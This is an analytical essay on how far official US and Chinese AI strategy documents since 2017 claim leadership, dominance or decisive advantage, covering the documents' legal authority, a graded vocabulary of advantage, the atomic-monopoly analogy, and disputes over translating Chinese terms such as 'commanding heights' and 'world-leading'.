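# Dominance language in official US and Chinese AI strategy documents since 2017

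## The documents and the authority they carry

Since 2017 the Chinese and US governments have both published strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of plans, presidential directives and commission reports. In these documents, officials set targets, assign tasks to ministries and agencies, and explain why their country needs to be ahead. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set a goal of reaching world-leading levels in AI by 2030. US administrations of both parties have promised to keep an American lead, and since 2025 the White House has called its aim "dominance".

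A government that says it must lead or dominate in AI may mean that the first state to gain the lead will prevail whatever its rival does next. Or it may mean what governments usually mean when they say this about an important industry, that it is better to be ahead than behind. A government that holds the first view has reason to accept risks, in safety and in its dealings with its rival, that would look foolish in a long competition where the lead can change hands. We can judge which meaning is intended partly from a document's wording, and in good part from who wrote it and whom they could bind by it.

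Most of the evidence comes from four documents. The oldest is China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which four specialists translated into English in *Full Translation* (2017) for DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body, published its *Final Report* (the Commission report). President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (the 2024 memorandum) in October 2024, and President Donald Trump's White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan) in July 2025. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the last two texts as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) and *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

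| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Intended audience | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 plan | State Council of China | Completed 8 July 2017, released 20 July | Cabinet plan that ministries and provinces must elaborate and carry out | Provincial governments, ministries, bodies directly under the State Council | 2030, with steps at 2020 and 2025 |
| The Commission report | NSCAI, a commission that Congress created | March 2021 | None: advice | President and Congress | The "AI era", with no end year for the strategy as a whole |
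| The 2024 memorandum | President Biden | 24 October 2024 | Directive to executive agencies, until President Trump replaced it in June 2026 | National security agencies; also companies, allies and rivals | Many tasks due within a year; annual reports for at least five years |
| The Action Plan | White House | 23 July 2025 | Recommendations to agencies, which need other legal authority to act | Mainly federal agencies | No end year |

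### From Party leadership to province

The State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) as an instruction, under a one-sentence notice, Document No. 35 of 2017, with the request (in English translation) to "please carefully implement" it. The polite wording is a formula, and the government of Zhejiang, a coastal province, used nearly the same words five months later when it sent *浙江省新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) to its cities and counties, adding only that they should take local conditions into account.

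The plan's authority starts with the Communist Party, above the State Council. Its opening paragraph cites the requirements of both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council as its basis. The closing chapter, in DigiChina's translation, assigns overall planning and the main decisions to a "leading small group", a committee of senior officials that coordinates policy across ministries. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology is to handle day-to-day implementation. Officials are to break the plan into tasks, name the unit responsible for each, write annual plans and evaluate progress midway.

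The State Council's national plan called for Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, a goal that is hard to check. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then wrote a three-year plan, dated 12 December 2017, expressly to carry out the national one, and set targets that officials could check. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry's targets for 2020 include neural-network chips that perform 128 trillion operations a second, Chinese speech recognition with 96% average accuracy, and translation between Chinese and English that is right more than 85% of the time.

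Zhejiang published its plan on 4 December, eight days before the ministry's, and set its own term of 2017 to 2022, with an outlook to 2030. Ministries and provinces thus work from the State Council's text in parallel, and they adopt its language along with its tasks. Zhejiang's officials wrote that they meant to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of development, the same military image that the State Council had used in describing AI technology in 2030. Since a province has no foreign state to defeat, there is some reason to interpret the image cautiously in the national plan too.

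The 2017 plan is not a law. DigiChina's translators called it an "important aspirational document", though they also stressed how much it set in motion. Since March 2026 China has had a statute on planning, which helps clarify the AI plan's status. According to China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the statute formalises a sequence in which the Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, reviews and approves. The sequence is older than the statute. *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the legislature's annual session turns into policy what senior Party leaders have largely decided beforehand.

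The UN Environment Programme's abstract of the statute defines its scope as the five-year plans for the whole economy, so a plan for a single technology falls outside it. According to China Policy's *Two Sessions*, Zhou Guangquan, a senior official of the legislature, argues that the law strictly subordinates local and sector plans to the national blueprint. If he is right, a five-year plan now prevails over the 2017 AI plan wherever the two differ. The State Council has meanwhile kept issuing AI documents in the old form. CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) translates a set of "opinions" that the State Council addressed to provinces and ministries, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

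### From statute to agency

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and controls federal spending. The President directs the executive branch through executive orders and memoranda, within the powers that the Constitution and statutes grant. Agencies then write the guidance, contracts and regulations that affect people outside government.

The 2024 memorandum is an example of the middle of this chain. In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, one subsection of which called for a memorandum on national security. He signed that memorandum a year later. In it he told named departments what they "shall" do and by when, asked for a companion framework on risk, and gave department heads 180 days to issue or update their own guidance. He also attached a classified annex. Officials have to follow these orders, but under the final clauses of the AGORA text, agencies carry out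 the memorandum only as far as the law and their budgets allow, and nobody outside government can sue to enforce it.

The budget limit has practical effect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that the memorandum uses the verb "coordinate" in its passage on power supply and data centres. CSIS read this as a quiet admission that Congress, the states and local governments hold most of the relevant authority. The White House could lead and persuade in these areas but had little power to command.

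A US president can cancel a predecessor's orders. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the 2024 memorandum that grew out of it stayed in force for more than another year, until one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it. The 2024 memorandum is therefore good evidence of what the US government had settled on in late 2024, but it is no evidence of current policy. China's 2017 plan, by contrast, has not gone through a change of ruling party and still has four years to run.

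The Action Plan recommends actions but gives agencies no authority to take them, so an agency that acts on a recommendation must find that authority elsewhere. Trump requested a plan in a January 2025 executive order, and the White House organized it into lists headed "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name a lead agency. AGORA labels both the Action Plan and the 2024 memorandum "enacted", although they differ in authority. The plan is still the White House's own statement of policy, and an agency head who ignored it would presumably face criticism from the White House.

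Congress created the Commission in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to make recommendations, which were not binding. Its 15 members, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, agreed on the final text by consensus. The Commission's influence depended on others adopting its proposals, and it supplied draft bills and draft executive orders. NSCAI reports in its preface that Congress had already put a number of its earlier recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Voting for a recommendation did not commit a legislator to the commissioners' reasons for it, so the report's account of the stakes represents only the commissioners' view.

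### Weighing one text against another

The best evidence of what a government has committed itself to is a text in force that binds officials. In the United States this means a statute, an executive order or a presidential memorandum, and in China a decision of the Party's Central Committee or a State Council document. Ministry, provincial and agency plans come next, since they show how officials interpreted their instructions. The Action Plan ranks a little below the binding texts. Speeches, fact sheets, advisory reports and think-tank papers rank lower still. The Commission report belongs to this last group, but it is among the four documents because so many officials took up its advice.

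Authority also varies within a single document. In the 2026 memorandum, Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", which is among the strongest phrases in the official record. The phrase appears in the section that states the memorandum's purpose. The orders with deadlines come later and concern procurement, computing facilities, training and testing. The defined terms include "reliability", "robustness" and "steerability", but not "decisive" or "advantage". No official has to report whether the country has such an advantage, and the text doesn't specify what would count as one. The phrase still carries some authority because a President chose to sign it, but less than an order would.

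Fact sheets are a step further removed from the orders. In the operative line of the memorandum, Trump only rescinds Biden's text. White House staff wrote in the *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum that Biden's text burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates", a charge Trump did not make in the memorandum itself. The Chinese government's English-language website announced the 2017 plan under the title *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), and a reader who saw only that page would mistake an instruction to every ministry for guidance.

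In speeches, officials tend to go beyond what their governments can deliver. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the 2024 memorandum, he spoke of adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years. CSIS put total US generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts. In the memorandum itself, Biden asked officials to coordinate on permits, approvals and incentives.

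This ranking is harder to apply to China, because a speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary, can outweigh a ministry's plan. The 2017 plan cites his "important sayings" among its guiding ideas. His speeches are therefore strong evidence of the direction of policy but weak evidence of a particular task or target. Other talks rank lower. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a briefing for senior officials, which shows what they heard but not what they concluded.

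Outside analysts can supply context that officials leave out, but they disagree even about a text's main subject. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets Trump's memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations collection *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum is all about trust. Neither analyst treats the "decisive" advantage as central.

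### Four terms, and what the public cannot see

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Official definitions differ, and neither Biden's 2024 memorandum nor Trump's 2026 memorandum contains one.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the best performance available at the time. Biden's 2024 memorandum uses nearly this definition, with performance measured by public benchmarks, and CSIS noted that it mostly leaves out the earlier generation of AI, such as face recognition. The State Council wrote its plan in 2017, before frontier models mattered much, and listed swarm intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence among its goals. A "lead in AI" therefore means rather different things in the two documents.

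Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The Biden administration wrote that the current way of developing AI "depends heavily" on it.

US export controls on China also show that the public reason for a policy can be narrower than the private one. These rules restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and the Biden administration introduced the main set in October 2022. In writing, officials justified them by the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, especially in connection with weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this was too weak a reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. CSIS, a think tank, concluded that the larger reason was the strategic importance of frontier AI, which was mostly unstated and became clear to outsiders only with the 2024 memorandum. This is an inference, though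 a well-informed one. If it is correct, anyone who relied on the official text of 2022 would have misjudged the policy for two years.

Committees draft these documents and agree on wording that several offices can accept, so a strong word in any of them may reflect conviction or only compromise. The drafters also know who will read them. CSIS counted four audiences for the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, including US adversaries, and observed that the drafters never mentioned China by name.

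The frankest assessments are probably secret. The classified annex to Biden's memorandum covered, among other things, how to counter adversaries' use of AI, so any judgement on whether a rival's lead could be reversed would probably be there. Trump ordered a new classified annex within 90 days of his own memorandum, making it due in early September 2026. The Commission also withheld classified material. The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) carries the line 此件公开发布 ("this document is for public release") under the date, which suggests that the State Council does not publish all its documents.

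## What leadership, dominance and decisive advantage each claim

The five English terms below run from the weakest claim about being ahead in AI to the strongest. Chinese expressions such as "commanding heights" have no fixed place in this order.

| Term | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | A benefit in a continuing contest, which rivals can offset or overtake |
| Leadership | Being ahead of others in some stated part of AI |
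| Dominance | A lead so large that rivals do not seriously contest it |
| Decisive advantage | A lead that lets its holder prevail over a rival whatever the rival then does |
| Permanent advantage | A decisive advantage that the rival can never reverse |

Leadership and dominance both describe a position. Neither word tells us what the position is good for, and that is what "decisive" adds.

A claim in one row of the table does not imply the claim in the next, as the following examples show. A country with cheap electricity has a competitive advantage in running data centres, but may still trail its rivals in every kind of AI model. The Soviet Union led in space when it launched the first satellite in 1957, but it did not dominate, because the United States launched its own about four months later. China dominated silk production for more than two thousand years by keeping the technique secret,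 but silk did not enable any dynasty to defeat whichever neighbour it chose. A decisive advantage can also be temporary. Suppose a state's defences will, for two years, stop every missile that its rival owns or could build in that time. The state wins if it attacks within those two years, but if it waits, the rival builds missiles that get through.

### The strongest version, and what critics did to it

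The strongest definition in the literature comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 about projects to build a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human. Such a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are great enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, also reports this definition. The decisive advantage in the table requires only that the holder can beat a particular rival, not every rival.

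He thought this possible because an AI system might at some point do most of the work of improving itself, after which progress would speed up sharply. In one of his examples, a project has a six-month lead that looks ordinary at first but becomes overwhelming, even though its rival keeps working. The leading project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the system drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the point where progress speeds up.

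*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom and narrows his definition to having "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". This is close to the table's wording, and it is easier to use than "world domination" because a sceptic can refute the claim by finding one move that the leader could not counter.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. It holds that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that state's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation credibly. The paper also argues that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state that leads in developing it may not gain a decisive advantage. A state might even gain more from using AGI widely than from building it first.

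*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead, which may be hard to establish when current cybersecurity can't stop a determined state from stealing a model. States that expect to end up subservient might also sabotage the leader's project or attack it physically. An official who claims a decisive AI advantage therefore has to believe that the lead will be large, that rivals can't steal or destroy what produces it, and that their nuclear weapons won't protect them. These objections don't prove that such an advantage is impossible.

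A claim of permanent advantage also assumes that, beyond a certain point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert statements, lists this as a separate proposition. It cites Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, on the possibility of turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage". "Durable" does not necessarily mean permanent, since a ten-year lead would be durable by the standards of most industries.

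### Four questions for any official sentence

With these distinctions in hand, we can put four questions to a sentence about being ahead in AI.

- **Rank:** ahead of whom?
- **Scope:** in which part of AI?
- **Payoff:** what does the lead bring?
- **Durability:** can the rival catch up?

Two invented sentences show how to apply the questions about rank, scope, payoff and durability. The first, "Our country will lead the world in AI research by 2035," claims only leadership. It ranks the country ahead of all others. Its scope is research, which excludes chip-making and military use but could be measured by papers, people or working models. It states no payoff, so readers who infer export earnings or world power are adding their own assumptions. It also gives a date for reaching the lead but no indication of how long the lead would last.

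Another example is the sentence "The first nation to build AGI will be able to overrule every other nation, whatever they do, and none will ever catch up." The rank is first. The scope is building AGI, so the sentence does not apply to a country that leads only in factory robots. The payoff is that the leader prevails over any rival, however the rival responds, which makes the advantage decisive. The last clause makes it permanent. Without that clause, the advantage would still be decisive, but its duration would be unspecified, and we should not assume it is permanent.

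The second sentence leaves open which nation will win. A government could write it as a warning if it expected to lose the race, or as a boast if it expected to win. A government can therefore believe that AI leadership is decisive without believing that its own country has it or will get it.

A document's silence about the payoff is weak evidence either way, because an official may have a firm view of the payoff and keep it out of a public text.

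### A hard case: the atomic monopoly

Experts and government officials often compare superintelligence with the early atomic age, including the years when only the United States had the bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The comparison is a good test of the definitions. From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States held the strongest rank a state can have because no other country had the bomb. But in June 1948 the Soviet Union still cut the land routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany, in the Cold War's first direct confrontation between the two countries' forces.

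*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a scholarly chapter on the crisis, gives figures that help explain the Soviet decision. The United States had 2 warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 of its bombers could deliver them, and its assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack, in which no crew hit its target. The Soviet Union had twice as many military personnel as the United States, and US policy-makers believed it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. American planners expected that defeating it would take a large ground war as well as an atomic campaign.

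So the grade of the American lead depends on the scope. The United States was dominant in atomic weapons for four years, though the Soviet Union was working hard to end that. In a war with the Soviet Union, its advantage was important but probably not decisive, because it could not have stopped Stalin from taking Western Europe.

Bostrom, however, thought that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years, or been in a position to get one. In an online discussion of his idea, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one commenter argued that the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs. Another answered that Russia had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The warhead counts support the second commenter, at least up to 1948.

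A lead may also fit the definition of decisive even though winning with it would kill more people than its holder would ever accept. Bostrom himself called the probable harm from conquest by nuclear war almost unthinkable. A government with such a lead will not be able to gain much from it, and its rival may guess this.

The chapter argues that the monopoly did have a benefit, because fear of an atomic war kept Soviet leaders cautious throughout. They left the Western airlift to Berlin largely alone, although jamming its radars would have badly hurt it. They let food and coal reach the western sectors from their own zone, made few preparations for a wider war, and accepted a political defeat in 1949 after the airlift succeeded. The chapter concedes that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders weighing an atomic response when they decided on the blockade, so this is partly an inference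 from how they behaved. If the inference is right, the monopoly made the opponent more careful, which is a useful advantage but far short of being able to prevail whatever the opponent does.

The United States badly misjudged how long its nuclear lead would last. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that in October 1946 analysts at the responsible CIA office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The National Security Archive dates the last repetition even later, to three days before President Harry Truman announced the test.

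The analysts went wrong partly because they assumed the Soviet Union would need as long as the American project had, although it had help from spies and German scientists and knew that a bomb could work. They also relied on British and American control of the best uranium sources outside America, and on Western restrictions on equipment exports. In 1947 a source at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when US production was 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal. But the analysts gave more weight to their own estimates of Soviet ore, which were based on pre-war geology and were too low. A government's confidence that its rival can't catch up is therefore poor evidence that the rival can't, though it does indicate what the government believes.

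### "Dominance" before AI

American officials used "dominance" for other ambitions well before they applied it to AI. In May 2000 General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed *Joint Vision 2020*, a statement of how the US armed forces should develop over twenty years. Its central aim was "full spectrum dominance", the ability of US forces, alone or with partners, to "defeat any adversary and control any situation" in every kind of military operation.

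Read alone, this phrase claims decisive advantage, but the surrounding pages are much more modest. The paper says that the United States would not necessarily keep a wide technological lead in all areas, and that adversaries would have access to much of the same technology and would adapt. It describes superiority in information as "transitory" and expects it to give a "competitive advantage" only when commanders turn it into better decisions. It also warns that victory would not come without casualties. The phrase seems to have alarmed few people in the field. In September 2000 Air & Space Forces Magazine called the language "standard stuff", built on the assumptions of a similar paper four years earlier.

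The second example is "energy dominance". In June 2017 President Trump told an audience at the Department of Energy that he wanted "energy dominance" as well as "energy independence". The White House's *President Trump Vows to Usher in Golden Era of American Energy Dominance* lists the six steps he announced: a review of nuclear energy policy, easier financing for coal plants overseas, an oil pipeline to Mexico, talks on selling natural gas to South Korea, approval of more gas exports from Louisiana, and a new programme of offshore oil and gas leases. Hendry (2017), in *Trump lays out plan for 'energy dominance'*, reported that the aim was to make the country "energy dominant" in the global market.

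Dominance here means a strong rank among the world's energy producers, and its scope is mostly fuel production and exports. The payoff is cheaper energy, jobs, and protection from foreign governments that use energy as a weapon. The only claim about durability is the promise of a "golden era". This kind of dominance doesn't imply that selling gas to South Korea lets the United States prevail over a rival whatever the rival does.

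This history weakens any inference from the word "dominance" alone. The word is evidence that an official believes in a decisive lead only to the extent that believers use it more often than other officials do. As an illustration, if believers used it in nine out of ten strategy papers and officials with ordinary ambitions used it in eight out of ten, a reader who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that a paper containing the word came from a believer at about 53%. The real frequencies are unknown, but they are probably close because politicians have also used "dominance" to describe gas exports.

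People who write about advanced AI have given "dominance" a stronger sense. The survey of doctrines that cites Amodei uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others. Officials might mean this by "dominance", or they might mean market share, depending on whether they picked up the word from that debate or from energy policy.

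## Translating "commanding heights", "world-leading" and related Chinese terms

Most English-speaking readers know the Chinese documents only in translation, and translators often have to decide how strong to make a claim. Chinese has no articles and usually doesn't mark plurals, so one phrase can mean "the centre" or "a centre". Several key terms also have both a mild and a strong English equivalent. Conclusions drawn from a single English word are therefore even less reliable for Chinese documents than for US ones.

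### The 2030 target sentence

The most quoted sentence in the State Council's 2017 plan sets the goal for 2030. It calls for AI theory, technology and applications to 总体达到世界领先水平 ("overall reach world-leading level") and 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心 ("become world main AI innovation centre"). The Chinese sentence doesn't name China, so translators add the name.

The English versions differ mostly in how they translate 主要 (zhuyao), which can mean main, principal or major. DigiChina's four translators chose a word that puts China first. One of them, Elsa Kania, used a different word with much the same effect in her part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis published the same day. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) made a rival translation of the State Council plan. The wording was more modest in news reports from the Associated Press (Mcdonald,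 2017, *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*) and the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang, 2017, *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*), and in the Chinese government's own English notice, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development*.

| Source | English wording | Rank a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | First |
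| Kania, in Creemers and colleagues | "premier innovation center" | First |
| FLIA | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | First |
| Mcdonald | "a principal world center for artificial intelligence innovation" | One of a few |
| Chinese government notice | "a global innovation center in this field" | One of several |
| Zhang | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" | One of any number |

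The rest of the plan supports both readings of 主要. When describing foreign competition, the State Council wrote of 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", where 世界主要 must refer to a group. But in the goals for 2025, AI becomes the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, which is most naturally translated as "the main driving force".

"A major world centre" seems slightly more likely than DigiChina's "the world's primary centre", although DigiChina's translation is legitimate. The 2030 sentence ends with the hope that China will 跻身 the front rank of innovative countries. This verb means to join or work one's way into a group, so it suits a country that expects to be among the leaders better than one that expects to stand alone at the top. The State Council used the same verb for the level of Chinese AI science and technology.

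DigiChina also leaves out 总体 (zongti), "overall" or "on the whole". China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a summary on a legal website, keeps it: Chinese AI "will generally be world-leading". When the word is omitted, the goal seems to cover theory, technology and applications without exception, but with it China could trail in some branches of AI and still meet the goal. 总体 also marks a step up in ambition, from some of the field to most of it, because for 2025 the State Council wanted only 部分 ("some") technologies and applications to be world-leading.

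Paraphrases of the sentence went further than any translation. Global Trade Alert's *China State Council released plan to nurture artificial intelligence AI industry* (2017) gives the goal as "unquestioned world leader". The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* has China as "the dominant global player". *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article in the Chinese trade magazine 中国经贸聚焦·英文版, refers to a "premier" centre and, a few lines later, says China is to support its "continued primacy in AI" by creating leading training bases. The Chinese line on those bases mentions only 一批 ("a batch") of them and has no word for primacy. None of these paraphrases is an absurd guess about what Chinese leaders would like, but readers who mistake them for the original text will wrongly think it claims dominance.

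### "World-leading" and "world advanced"

世界领先水平 (shijie lingxian shuiping, "world-leading level") ranks above 世界先进水平 (shijie xianjin shuiping, "world advanced level"). 领先 literally means to be ahead, and 先进 means advanced. Chinese expert panels have long used both words as grades when appraising research results in engineering, medicine and other fields. The 2017 plan calls for China to match the "advanced" grade by 2020 and to reach the "leading" grade in parts of AI by 2025 and overall by 2030.

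English versions easily lose the distinction between "advanced" and "leading", because the words are nearly synonyms in English official prose. The State Council wanted the AI industry's competitiveness to reach 国际领先水平, the "leading" grade, by 2030, but FLIA translated this as "international advanced level". Readers of FLIA's version would conclude that the government wanted less from its companies than from its laboratories. DigiChina correctly translates the phrase as "world-leading".

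Even the higher grade, 世界领先 ("world-leading"), doesn't mean first place. The State Council wrote that Chinese speech and image recognition were already 世界领先 in 2017, shortly before it conceded large gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also wanted "a number of" 全球领先 ("globally leading") AI companies by 2020, which couldn't all be first. English uses "world-leading" the same way for dozens of universities. DigiChina's translation strengthened the claim about speech recognition by using "Leading the world", which in English can describe only one country.

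### High ground and "commanding heights"

The three characters of 制高点 (zhigaodian) mean "control", "high" and "point". The term comes from warfare, where it refers to ground from which troops can see and fire on everything around them. It appears twice in the 2017 plan. In one passage, China is to occupy the 制高点 of AI science and technology by 2030. The other sets no date and calls for theory that is out in front, technology that holds the 制高点, and applications that are safe and controllable.

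DigiChina and FLIA both translate 制高点 as "commanding heights". This keeps the military image but adds an unnecessary association with Lenin, who in the early 1920s let private trade return to Soviet Russia while the state kept heavy industry, banking and foreign trade. English readers who know this history might infer that Beijing means to own the AI industry, or to steer the rest of the economy through it. Chinese officials usually use another term for that idea, 经济命脉, the "lifelines" of the economy. The basic principles of the 2017 plan also include a leading role for the market, and companies are meant to choose the technical routes. Translating 制高点 as "high ground" would avoid the confusion.

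制高点 ("commanding heights") most likely means the most valuable position in a field, rather than control over everyone else, as the military image might suggest. In the sentence that sets the 2030 goal, the State Council paired the term with "important influence" in international AI research, which would be a strange understatement if the position gave control of the field. It also used the related word 高地 ("high ground") for a pool of talented people and for the industrial clusters that local governments were to build. A country can have many such high grounds, and no single one is decisive. Zhejiang's use of 制高点 for its own development fits this looser sense. We can't tell from the image whether a rival could take the position back.

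### Advantage, initiative and control

先发优势 (xianfa youshi) literally means "first-start advantage", and both translations give "first-mover advantage", the ordinary term in business economics for what a company gains by entering a market early. Chinese economists also use the opposite term, 后发优势, for what a poor country gains by copying others' technology. The State Council wanted to "build" a first-mover advantage although it admitted that China was behind, so it presumably meant in branches of AI that nobody had yet developed. The expression claims a competitive advantage, though first movers often lose their markets.

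The second half of the expression, 优势 (youshi), occurs throughout the plan. The State Council wrote of China's 优势 in data and market demand, a new competitive 优势, and the socialist system's 优势 in concentrating resources. DigiChina and FLIA translate the word as "advantage" in all these places, where "dominance" would not make sense.

主动权 (zhudongquan) means "the initiative", from 主动, "active", whose opposite is 被动, "passive". In Mao Zedong's writing on war, an army has the initiative when it can act freely and the enemy isn't forcing its moves. The 2017 plan uses the related expression 战略主动, "strategic initiative", for what China must hold in international competition. If the phrase carries Mao's sense, it includes escaping pressure as much as applying it.

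Just before 主动, the State Council used a stronger term, writing that the major developed countries were trying to grasp the 主导权 (zhudaoquan), the power to lead or control. DigiChina translates 主导 as "dominant" in the heading "Market-Dominant", yet both DigiChina and FLIA translate 主导权 and 主动 as "initiative", so in English the two sides appear to want the same thing. In Chinese, other countries are reaching for control while China tries to keep its freedom of action. This contrast flatters China and may be no more than rhetoric, but readers of the English translations can't see it.

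The board-game term 先手棋 (xianshouqi), roughly "first-hand move", has led to a similar dispute. Rush Doshi, who served on Biden's National Security Council, translated it as "offensive moves" in a 2021 book and took it as a sign of a more assertive Chinese strategy. *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), a study by the US research organisation RAND, instead translated it as "taking the initiative", according to Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*. RAND has since withdrawn the study for further review, so it shouldn't settle the dispute, but the term's literal meaning supports "taking the initiative".

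自主创新 (zizhu chuangxin) raises a milder problem. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) reports that translators usually write "indigenous innovation" and sometimes "independent innovation". "Indigenous" suggests that foreigners have no part in the work, while "independent" suggests only that China doesn't rely on them. Kania described the 2017 plan as a pursuit of "indigenous innovation", but the plan uses the Chinese term only in the name of a type of industrial zone. The later slogan 科技自立自强 (keji zili ziqiang) is more explicit. It means that China should stand on its own feet and make itself strong in science and technology. The usual English translation, "self-reliance", leaves out the second part.

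霸权 (baquan) means "hegemony", and Chinese officials use it only to describe other countries. English-speaking scholars can call a state hegemonic as a neutral description of its power, but 霸 suggests a bully or a tyrant, and the preamble to China's constitution commits the country to opposing 霸权主义, "hegemonism". *China Trends 14* (2022), a survey of Chinese foreign policy writing by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, found that Chinese authors present their country as non-hegemonic. The word's absence from China's AI goals is therefore not evidence of modest aims, because officials would avoid it whatever their aims were. Translating the White House's "dominance" into Chinese as 霸权 would make an American boast read as an accusation, while 主导地位 ("leading position") would roughly preserve the original meaning.

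### "Win the advantage" or "have the dominant position"

The best-studied case of a translator finding dominance in a Chinese text involves a 2013 speech by Xi Jinping, unrelated to AI, part of which the Party journal Qiushi printed in 2019. In November 2020 the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff published a paper on China's long-term aims that quoted the speech as calling for "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". From this and other evidence, the staff concluded that China seeks global hegemony. Several commentators cited the same line as proof that debate about China's intentions could stop.

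Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, checked the original Chinese in *Translation Matters*. Xi's words were 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, literally "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". The mark between the phrases is the enumeration comma (、), which separates items in a list. The State Department's staff turned the list into a sequence that ends in a dominant position, although Xi's last item was the future. Johnston also found that the order hardly matters to Chinese writers. About a quarter of the newspaper articles he surveyed put "advantage" first, and Xi varies the order too.

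The word translated as "dominant position" is 优势. Johnston accepts that dictionaries list "dominant position" as one of its meanings, but he would expect a writer who meant that to add 地位 ("position"). He also notes that official English versions of the phrase use "advantages" or "competitiveness".

He then looked at who uses the three phrases and what they use them to describe. He lists 13 kinds of context, including high technology in Hunan province, the development of the city of Hohhot, discipline within the Party, and students' prospects in their own lives. He also searched the Central Party School's website, where he expected to find guidance for senior officials, and got 24 hits on topics including Covid-19, manufacturing and the failings of lazy young officials. The translation "have the dominant position globally" makes no sense in most of these contexts. Johnston concludes that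 the expression is usually an exhortation, a "rhetorical fist pump".

Johnston also tested whether the words might be a code. The Party uses fixed formulas called 提法 (tifa), which RAND describes as coded terms with their own rules that outsiders easily misread. Xi's speech combined the three phrases with a call to build a socialism superior to capitalism, and the State Department's reading depends on that link. In a database of Chinese journals, Johnston found over 2,000 articles that mention "superior socialism" and 692 that use the three phrases. Only 36 articles have both in the same paragraph or sentence, about 5% of the 692, and almost all of those were quoting Xi's speech. Of 381 articles on Xi's diplomatic thought, one used the three phrases.

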